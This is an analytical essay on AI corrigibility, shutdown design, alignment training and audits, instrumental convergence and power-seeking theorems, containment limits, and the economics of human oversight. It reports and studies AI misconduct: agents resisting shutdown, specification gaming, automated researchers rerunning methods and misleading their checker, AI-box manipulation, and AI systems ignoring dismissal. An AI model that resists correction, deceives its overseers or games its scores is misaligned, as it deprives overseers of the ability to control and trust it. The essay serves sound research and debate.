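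If an agent has complete preferences and no preference between two options, slightly improving either one will make the agent prefer it. People often don't work this way. Thornley might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either of them. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

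He starts from the premise that developers may fail to make AI want what people want, or even to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Both goals depend on complicated human preferences. Whether an agent is manipulating its user or pleasing her, for example, depends on what she would object to. He assumes that training is more likely to succeed with a simple rule, and suggests that the agent should have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, where a life lasts until somebody shuts the agent down. It should never prefer a longer life to a shorter one, or the reverse, however much better one is by its own standards.

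Suppose an agent manages a user's savings and will run for either one day or two, with equal probability. It earns $100 if it runs for one day and $300 if it runs for two. For $10, it can make the shutdown button harder to press and cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10 percent. An ordinary agent that maximises average earnings pays the $10, because this raises the average from $200 to $270. Thornley's agent compares one-day runs with each other and two-day runs with each other. If it paid, it would have $90 instead of $100 after a one-day run, and $290 instead of $300 after a two-day run. Paying is worse in both comparisons, so it leaves the button alone.

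Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, his agents always pursue their goals as effectively as possible while ignoring how likely each possible lifespan is, much as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change the date of their death. He argues that these agents won't resist shutdown, because resisting almost always takes some effort. The argument applies even to an agent with a useless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

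Agents also have to keep following the rule after training. Thornley's method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices, so it has to choose at random. He and his colleagues found that this worked on simple agents. Critics also worry that agents with incomplete preferences are easy to exploit. Somebody could trade Thornley pistachio for his mint with chips, then plain mint for the pistachio, and leave him worse off. A capable agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan that avoids such losses and stick to it.

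The argument is valid, but it depends on the agent having to give something up to resist. If the agent could sell parts of the button for a dollar, it would be a dollar richer however long it lived, so it would seem to have a reason to sell them. A nearly identical case in Carey's paper defeats one version of utility indifference. Thorstad objects that designs of this kind impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make systems worse at their work. For example, a delivery robot that acts as if nothing could shorten its life might not bother to avoid traffic unless its designers gave it some other reason to. If the tax is high enough, firms will choose less corrigible systems.

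*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the approaches by treating shutdown as a game in which the AI is uncertain about what people want, as Russell proposes, and also has incomplete preferences.

### Training and testing

AI companies train their language models instead of writing utility functions for them. They start with an enormous amount of text, then train the model further on examples of good behaviour and reward it for answers that people or other AI systems judge to be better. Nobody can identify the resulting goals by inspecting the finished model, so companies have to test what it does.

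Some of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Others are audits, in which one AI system invents situations to tempt another into bad behaviour and a judge, often a third system, scores the result. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn recordings of an agent's work into tests of whether the agent stops when an authorised person tells it to. A good result is evidence only about situations like the ones in the test. Anthropic admitted in September 2026, after incidents involving its own models, that its audits before release hadn't revealed such severe misalignment.

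Companies increasingly use AI to do the training as well. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that finds safety faults in models and corrects them through further training. The agent made models less likely to flatter users, show political bias or give in to certain tricks.

### Weaker supervisors for stronger systems

Training and testing an AI system both require someone who can tell good answers from bad ones, and people may not be able to do this for systems far more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem by using a weak AI model in place of the human. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then measure how much of the performance gap between the two models this training closes. For example, the weak model might get 60 percent of answers right, while the strong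 model would get 80 percent if trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75 percent after training on the weak model's labels, it has closed three-quarters of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an attempt to have AI agents do this research. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that human researchers recovered 23 percent of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 percent in five days for about $18,000. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical. However, the experimenters could check the results only because they knew the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a system more capable than its supervisors.

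### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in small language models: flattery, giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, making unsupported claims, social bias, violating privacy, exploiting flaws in a goal, and concealing uncertainty.

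For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, measuring how far it had moved from its original score towards a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these improvements, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve.

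The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. For every fault, their top-scoring method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and models trained with them did better than the untrained models in nearly all the audits.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20 percent. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the humans had up to eight hours and no chance to revise. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat.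 A more informative finding is that agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating with 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI system that checked its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result. The checker was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may well have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

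The methods may also have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their test could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten models became worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

In most of the study, a strong AI system corrected much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also tested a case closer to the real problem, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, and used only about 2,400 training examples. The corrected model then scored 65 percent in an audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

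This is good evidence that a slightly weaker system can reduce known faults in a stronger one, but it is little evidence about systems far more capable than their supervisors. On the capability index that Chen and colleagues used, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158. The early version had also received some alignment training already. The ten faults included power seeking, which is related to resistance to shutdown, but not resistance to shutdown itself. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how companies make their agents more capable.

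The method also works only on faults that researchers already know how to measure. A new kind of misbehaviour in a more capable model would have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring. They also expect alignment to progress more slowly than capability. Their agents could test an idea in half an hour, but some faults may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. Testing a fix for those faults would take many long runs.

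## The view that more capable AI will escape human control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people won't get a second try with AI that is far more capable than humans, whereas engineers usually make a design safe by finding out how it fails and trying again. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares is its president, and both helped write the 2015 paper on the shutdown button. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). They write of the title, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes that line before dismissing the book as a chain of thought experiments.

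The argument is older than the book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a more cautious version in *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell accepts much of the reasoning for machines with fixed objectives, which is why he wants to build machines that are unsure what people want. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Training won't give those systems exactly the goals that people intend.
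3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and to gain resources.
4. A sufficiently capable system can defeat attempts to stop it.

If all four hold, people lose control even though nobody wanted that to happen and the system bears them no ill will.

### Goals that training leaves open

Companies have a commercial reason to build systems that pursue goals by themselves. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that companies want "AI employees" that can act as independently as human ones. Even a chatbot may have to plan research, carry it out and deal with errors before answering a question.

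Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* why a more capable AI would need desires, since most technology works without them. But the argument that such an AI will escape human control doesn't depend on desires in the human sense. An agent that looks for another route whenever somebody blocks the first one is in practice pursuing a goal, whatever is going on inside it.

Training may produce the wrong goal because developers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward something easier to measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated agent whose reward depended on having few visibly dry tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the tomatoes. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. One agent, rewarded for reaching a coin, kept going to the coin's old position after the coin had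 moved. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests.

Russell imagines the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials.

Bostrom adds that greater intelligence wouldn't correct the goal. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. A superintelligent system might fully understand what its makers wanted and still care only about producing paperclips.

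Thorstad accepts that training leaves faults but doubts they will be large enough to matter. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The agents with the tomatoes and the keys were very simple, while language models are trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge, including morality. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

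That is weak evidence, because a system can know a rule without being guided by it, just as a swindler can pass an ethics exam. Thorstad makes a better point, that no known agent has learned a wrong goal close to one that would disempower humanity. He wrote this in June 2026, just before far more capable agents broke into Hugging Face, but in Christiano's account those agents had no ambition to take over fully either.

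### Different goals, similar means

Instrumental convergence connects a wrong goal to a loss of control. Bostrom lists five things that would help an agent with almost any goal: staying in operation, keeping the same goal, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gaining resources. Suppose a superintelligent system wants only to calculate digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, but people might switch it off or use materials it needs. Yudkowsky says that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

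Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much of his time. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should go straight to the shop, because stopping to develop better technology or hoard resources would delay the milk.

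An agent's goals can also conflict with each other. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which can seek power without destroying all their rivals if they give even modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries. The argument therefore depends on a strong form of convergence, in which a system wants power so much that it would disempower humanity to get it.

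The milk example supports the sceptics mainly for goals that are short and easy to satisfy. If a company tells an agent to maximise profit over ten years, more resources may always be useful to the agent. The case for convergence is therefore stronger for the long projects that companies most want to hand over.

Philosophers dispute even individual items on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rational agents will tend to protect their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do what one of its goals requires. But Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on the list, because an agent that lets its desires change leaves later decisions to a version of itself that may want something else.

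### Only one real test

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people to let it work at first, and might have to manipulate them, according to The Spectator. In a 2002 experiment run by Yudkowsky, someone playing an AI locked in a box had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper, over online chat, to let it out. The gatekeepers were told that the AI was dangerous, and the player had nothing of value to offer them, yet at least two let it out. An informal game is weak evidence of how trained security staff would behave, but it does suggest that an AI isn't safely contained just because only a person can release it.

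Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that defenders will have powerful AI too. That helps only if the defenders can trust their own AI, which again depends on whether the premise about training is true.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, and then have to rely on those methods for a system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

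Suppose each version of a safety method has a 30 percent chance of working. Engineers who can try ten versions have a 97 percent chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.7¹⁰), compared with 30 percent for engineers who get one attempt.

If weak AI systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, attempts to control the weak ones are practice for controlling the strong ones. Some of the fixes that Chen and colleagues' AI agents found for small models also worked on larger ones. This is encouraging, but the larger models were still far too weak to take over anything. Yudkowsky and Soares expect behaviour to change once a system is strong enough to take over, because a system with goals of its own has reason to behave well until then.

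### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some critics think that talk of AI seeking power projects human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe an agent's world as a finite set of states, such as the positions in a game, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a score. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

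Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or keep running and settle in one of three rooms. Shutdown and the three rooms have the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. If the agent maximizes its long-run average score, it will shut down only when shutdown has a 4, which is true in six of the 24 possible orders. With 999 rooms and a different score for each outcome, it would shut down in only one order in a thousand.

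Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of the scores favour keeping options open as favour closing them off, and often many more. They define the power of a state as the average reward an agent can obtain from it across many possible goals. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, one that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose among three can expect 3/4.

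In the video game Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. A perfect player would therefore have reason to stay alive under most ways of scoring the game, even those unrelated to the usual points.

The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, so they don't show that trained AI systems seek power. Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and training rarely makes them optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to more realistic cases, but they haven't proved it. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking would disempower other agents.

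Developers don't choose scores at random, so 18 orders out of 24 also doesn't mean a 75 percent chance of resisting shutdown. Thorstad uses his own values as an example. He likes helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. If somebody swapped those two scores, he would rob her, but his upbringing made such a swap very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more orders in which he would do harm, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have one of them.

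He also shows how to reverse the count. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most arrangements favour going there. But a sensible agent would probably see little difference between counting sheep forever and being off, so the number of available states is a poor guide to what it will do.

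Given these objections, we can't derive a probability from the theorems. But Turner and colleagues do show that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without having a human survival instinct. Thornley's later theorems about shutdown also support this conclusion.

### Goals chosen at random

Gallow asks what would happen if training left an AI system's goals to chance. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, so random desires give her no general tendency to choose survival, technology or resources.

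Gallow does find three weaker tendencies. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that lead to more choices later, and, in many cases, options that preserve her desires. But an option that leads to more choices later can also put her survival at risk. Suppose Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. She will probably play, because playing opens up more possible plans. Gallow concludes that these tendencies "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

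Another of his results is less reassuring. In a decision with n options, random desires give each option a chance of at least

1 / 2^(n − 1)

With four options, that is 12.5 percent. If one option would remove people from power, a 12.5 percent chance of Sia choosing it would be alarming, even though Sia would more likely choose another.

Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He defines power as the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If that option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and may take some risk to get it.

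Real options are rarely so easy to compare. In one of Tarsney's proofs, an agent facing ten possible outcomes chooses between two kinds of power. It can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the average value of each option for two agents that score every outcome as either 0 or 1.

| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
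|---|---|---|
| Nine good outcomes, one bad | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One good outcome, nine bad | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome. Nobody can predict which option an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can solve this problem.

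The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Hardly any agent in his model would turn it down, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. The theory is therefore most predictive for AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power, and much less so where many agents hold each other in check and seeking power is risky. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems in check by limiting what each one can do. If those limits hold, instrumental convergence is much less of a threat, even if it is true.

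Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how much weight the larger argument deserves. But he says even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

### Can anyone prove an AI system safe?

Some researchers argue that control is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) bases this argument on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program.

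Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that nobody can contain it. They argue that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it would harm people. If one existed, it could be given any program that does nothing to the outside world, with an added instruction to harm people as soon as the program finishes. The combined program is harmful only if the original one stops, so the checker would reveal whether any program stops. Turing showed that this is impossible.

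The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence. An old laptop can also run programs whose behaviour no general procedure can predict, and people still control their laptops. The theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program correctly, but not one that judges only some of them. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the same point about the halting problem.

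Suppose the bakery owner has two programs for ordering flour. One checks the stock once a day for seven days and orders at most ten sacks each time. The owner can easily prove that it will stop after a week and order no more than 70 sacks. The other goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and orders a million sacks if it finds one. The owner can't know whether it will ever place the order without settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

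But she can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of safety. She will turn away some harmless programs, but if her proofs are right, no harmful one will get through. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as stopping harmful programs and allowing all others. Their theorem rules out doing both perfectly, but it doesn't rule out her policy.

They reply that formal proof works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence useful enough to help with epidemics or climate change would have to take in the state of the whole world. They may well be right about the superintelligence, but that is a judgement about what useful AI requires, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

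Today's AI systems are not designed so that people can prove how they will behave. It is easy to prove that a language model will finish producing each piece of text, because doing so takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. Proving that the model will never deceive a user is far harder, because nobody knows how to express "deceive" as a condition on billions of learned numbers, and the model's behaviour also depends on what people and websites send it.

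Engineers can prove much more about the software around the model. They could prove that a payment program always enforces the bakery's spending limit, but they couldn't prove that the owner will never agree to raise it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly that controlling advanced AI is impossible. He says people can't fully predict, explain or verify what a more intelligent system will do, and that anyone who claims such a system is controllable should have to prove it. One of his examples is the command "Disobey!", which no system can carry out without contradicting itself. He takes this to show that complete control by command is impossible.

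But no company needs to give that command. Control also doesn't require perfect prediction, since a beginner who can't predict a chess program's next move can still close the program. Yampolskiy's argument about verification is stronger, because a company that can't check a system's work may not know when to stop it.

### What would weaken the argument

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is justified only if all four premises are almost certain. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four falls to 6 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but a 6 percent chance of losing control would still be too large for a forecaster to ignore.

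In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book's predictions can't be tested. Erdil and Besiroglu also wrote the paper that treats misalignment as something that slows growth. The objection is fair for the final catastrophe, which nobody could observe and then report, but less so for the premises, most of which researchers can study in existing systems.

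The argument depends most on its premise about training. Gallow and Tarsney use random goals to represent ignorance of an AI's goals, so their results have little bearing on real systems if training reliably gets goals roughly right. The premise would be weaker if researchers could read a model's goals from its internal workings and correctly predict what it would do in situations its developers had never tried. Researchers can also compare weaker and stronger models in unfamiliar settings to test Thorstad's suggestion that learned goals go wrong less often as training covers more situations.

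The view also depends heavily on the premise that a capable system can defeat attempts to stop it. That premise would seem less likely if defenders with AI kept out attackers with equally good AI as both improved, or if weaker monitors regularly caught stronger systems that were trying hard to evade them.

Convergence would be in doubt if agents on long projects regularly passed up useful money or access even though no one had trained them to do so. The premise about long-term goals would fail if companies earned as much from supervised tools as from independent agents. In Sytsma's model, the economy grows much faster with agents, which suggests that companies would earn more from them.

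The claim that the first critical attempt must succeed is the hardest to test, because Yudkowsky and Soares can always say that the systems tested so far were too weak to count. Researchers could still use each model's failures to predict how the next, more capable one will fail, and check how often they are right. Many accurate predictions in a row would be evidence that practice on weaker systems helps with stronger ones.

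## Does faster growth depend on giving up human control?

Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI system that takes control from people. But firms may also choose to give up control, because checking what an AI system does takes time and a firm that checks less can produce more. If economies grow fastest where people supervise AI least, a forecast that assumes both very fast growth and human control may contradict itself.

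### What checking costs

Take a task that a person does in 60 minutes. An AI system does it almost instantly and gets it right 90 percent of the time. A person checks each result in 15 minutes, catches every error and redoes the failed tasks by hand. The average task then takes

15 + 0.10 × 60 = 21 minutes

of human time, which saves the firm 65 percent without giving up any supervision.

The firm could also skip the check. It would then spend no human time, but one task in ten would contain an uncaught error. If each uncaught error harms the firm as much as losing E minutes of work, skipping the check is better for the firm when 0.10 × E is less than 21, which means E is below 210 minutes.

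| Share of tasks the AI gets right | Human time per task with checking | Skipping the check pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 minutes | 210 minutes (3.5 hours) |
| 99% | 15.6 minutes | 1,560 minutes (26 hours) |
| 99.9% | 15.06 minutes | 15,060 minutes (251 hours) |

Better systems therefore give firms a stronger motive to stop checking. At 99 percent reliability, a checker works 25 hours to find one error. If she catches only half the errors, her work is worth even less, and the threshold at 90 percent reliability rises from 210 to 360 minutes.

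Skipping the check is often sensible, since many errors cost little. But E is what an error costs the firm, and a firm that doesn't pay for damage to outsiders will leave that damage out. It will also estimate E from errors it has already seen, so if an agent behaves well until it has more access, the estimate would not include the serious error it makes later.

Checking also limits how much the firm can gain. Each check takes 15 minutes however good the AI becomes, so a worker who checks everything can finish at most four tasks in the time one used to take. To go faster, the firm has to check more quickly, check only some of the work, or have a machine do the checking.

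### Code review in 2026

Software companies have already reached this limit. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague can review before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, and gave them a year. By the tenth month, the average developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90 percent of them to AI.

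| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, whole company (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People at the company reviewed more pull requests but couldn't keep up with the increase. If the 89 percent applies to early 2025, humans reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests by the end of the period, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

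Quality did not drop suddenly. Developers had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The skipped reviews might have caught few problems, in which case the company was right to skip them. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain later. The company also did not limit developers' spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most firms should expect.

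Evidence from other organisations points the same way, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. For the most automated group, called "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 percent. It was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of these people never had much of their work reviewed. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

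Less review doesn't amount to loss of control, because all these organisations could still undo a change or stop using an agent. But they would first have to notice a reason to do so, and fewer people were looking for one.

### When checking limits growth

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of growth around this problem. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. This gives four kinds of work:

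| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first AI products to spread widely were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. As agents take on longer jobs, Catalini and colleagues expect more work to fall in the runaway risk zone. Firms will use AI for this work anyway, because they keep the gains and other people bear part of the risk. Measured output then rises, but it includes some output that nobody wanted.

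They also expect fewer people to be able to check work. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, so a firm that automates those tasks stops training its future checkers. Meanwhile, experienced staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

Firms can have AI check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. If one system makes an error in 10 percent of tasks and a second misses 10 percent of those errors, 1 percent of tasks contain an uncaught error. If the second system is so similar to the first that it misses half of the errors, the figure rises to 5 percent, though the firm may still believe it is 1 percent.

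The theory is probably too pessimistic about how hard it is to check AI's work. Engineers can write automatic tests, and mathematicians can write proofs in a form that a simple program can verify. In the example above, cutting the check from 15 minutes to five at 99 percent reliability lowers the threshold for skipping it from 1,560 minutes to 560. Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend investing in better checking tools and making firms liable for what their agents do. It is unclear whether checking will improve as fast as the work gets harder to check, and they mostly assume that it won't.

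### Why explosive growth might require an AI takeover

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner make the stronger claim that growth can't explode without an AI takeover. They don't recommend a takeover, and they think society should pay a great deal to avoid the risk.

In their model, output is

output = F(α × K, A × (h × N + ψ × χ × K))

The first input is physical action by machines. K is the capital stock, and α measures how much of it becomes physical action. The second input is thinking. N people with average skill h do some of it, and programs with efficiency ψ do the rest on χ × K units of computing hardware. A is the level of technology. Production needs both action and thinking, so a lot of one can't replace the other.

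The plus sign means that programs can replace people in every kind of thinking. The economy can then grow about as fast as firms add computing power, which Growiec and Prettner put at 20 to 30 percent a year. If people still have to do some of the thinking, the economy is limited by N, which hardly grows.

Production also depends on decisions by managers, politicians and generals. If people keep making them, those decisions become a bottleneck. Full automation has to include them, so Growiec and Prettner conclude that a growth explosion requires an AI takeover. They expect growth to be faster than today but not explosive if transformative AI arrives and people stay in charge.

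Some doubt that people would stay in charge for long, because a firm that kept slow human decision-makers would lose customers to one that didn't, and somebody would eventually be tempted by the faster growth that everyone else was passing up. Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, adds that automation brings the largest gains when it covers a whole process, because a human decision in the middle often delays the rest.

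### How much growth fits within human control

How far human decisions limit output depends on how much of the work they make up. Imagine a project that takes 100 days, of which 95 are work that AI can speed up and five are decisions by people. If the AI does its part X times as fast, output rises to

Y = 1 / (0.95 / X + 0.05)

times its old level. When X is 10, the project takes 14.5 days and output rises 6.9-fold. When X is 100, it takes just under six days and output rises 16.8-fold. Even with infinitely fast machines the decisions still take five days, so output can never rise more than 20-fold.

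This limits the level of output, but an economy could still grow very fast before reaching that limit. The table shows what would happen if the whole economy worked like this project and X doubled every year.

| Year | Speed of automated work (X) | Output (Y) | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 83% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.9 | 70% |
| 4 | 16 | 9.1 | 54% |
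| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 37% |
| 6 | 64 | 15.4 | 23% |
| 7 | 128 | 17.4 | 13% |
| 8 | 256 | 18.6 | 7% |

Growth stays above 30 percent a year for five years, exceeding Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, while people still make all the decisions in that 5 percent. At a steady 10 percent a year, an economy would need 31 years to become 20 times larger. Nobody knows whether automated work will speed up this quickly, but leaving those decisions to people would still allow large gains for years or even decades.

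The ceiling could also be much higher. The example assumes that nothing can make up for a shortage of human decisions, so σ is zero in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. If σ is 0.5 and people still keep 5 percent of the tasks, the formula gives a ceiling of 400.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also finds that very fast growth doesn't require full automation. In its GATE model with default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of them. These results depend heavily on how much slow progress on some tasks limits the gains from others, which is hard to measure.

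Growiec and Prettner may therefore be right about growth that continues at such rates indefinitely, but their argument is much weaker for the 10 or 20 years that most productivity forecasts cover.

### Delegating decisions without losing control

People can also raise the ceiling by making fewer decisions. If they hand over four of the five days of decisions in the example, the ceiling rises from 20 to 100. Growiec and Prettner would see this as a step towards takeover, but their definition of takeover also requires that people can't intervene. The bottleneck argument shows only that people have to stop making most decisions themselves, not that they have to give up the power to intervene.

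Shareholders in a large company delegate nearly all its decisions to managers, and may meet only once a year. They still have control because they can dismiss the managers. This power takes almost no time until they use it, so it doesn't slow production. People could have a similar power over AI systems that run factories or make investments.

Shareholders can use this power because independent auditors can tell them when something is wrong, courts can enforce their vote, and other people can do a dismissed manager's job. With AI, each of these safeguards could fail. If AI systems both prepare and audit the accounts, the owners may never learn that they have a reason to act. A dismissed manager would soon lose access to the building, but an AI system that controls the company's computers could ignore its dismissal. Even if the owners can remove the system, its replacement may be another copy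 of the same model.

Speed weakens the comparison further. A manager who makes 20 decisions a day makes about 1,200 between quarterly board meetings, while an AI system that makes 20 a second makes about 158 million. The board would see the results too late to stop the worst decisions, so automatic limits would have to stop them.

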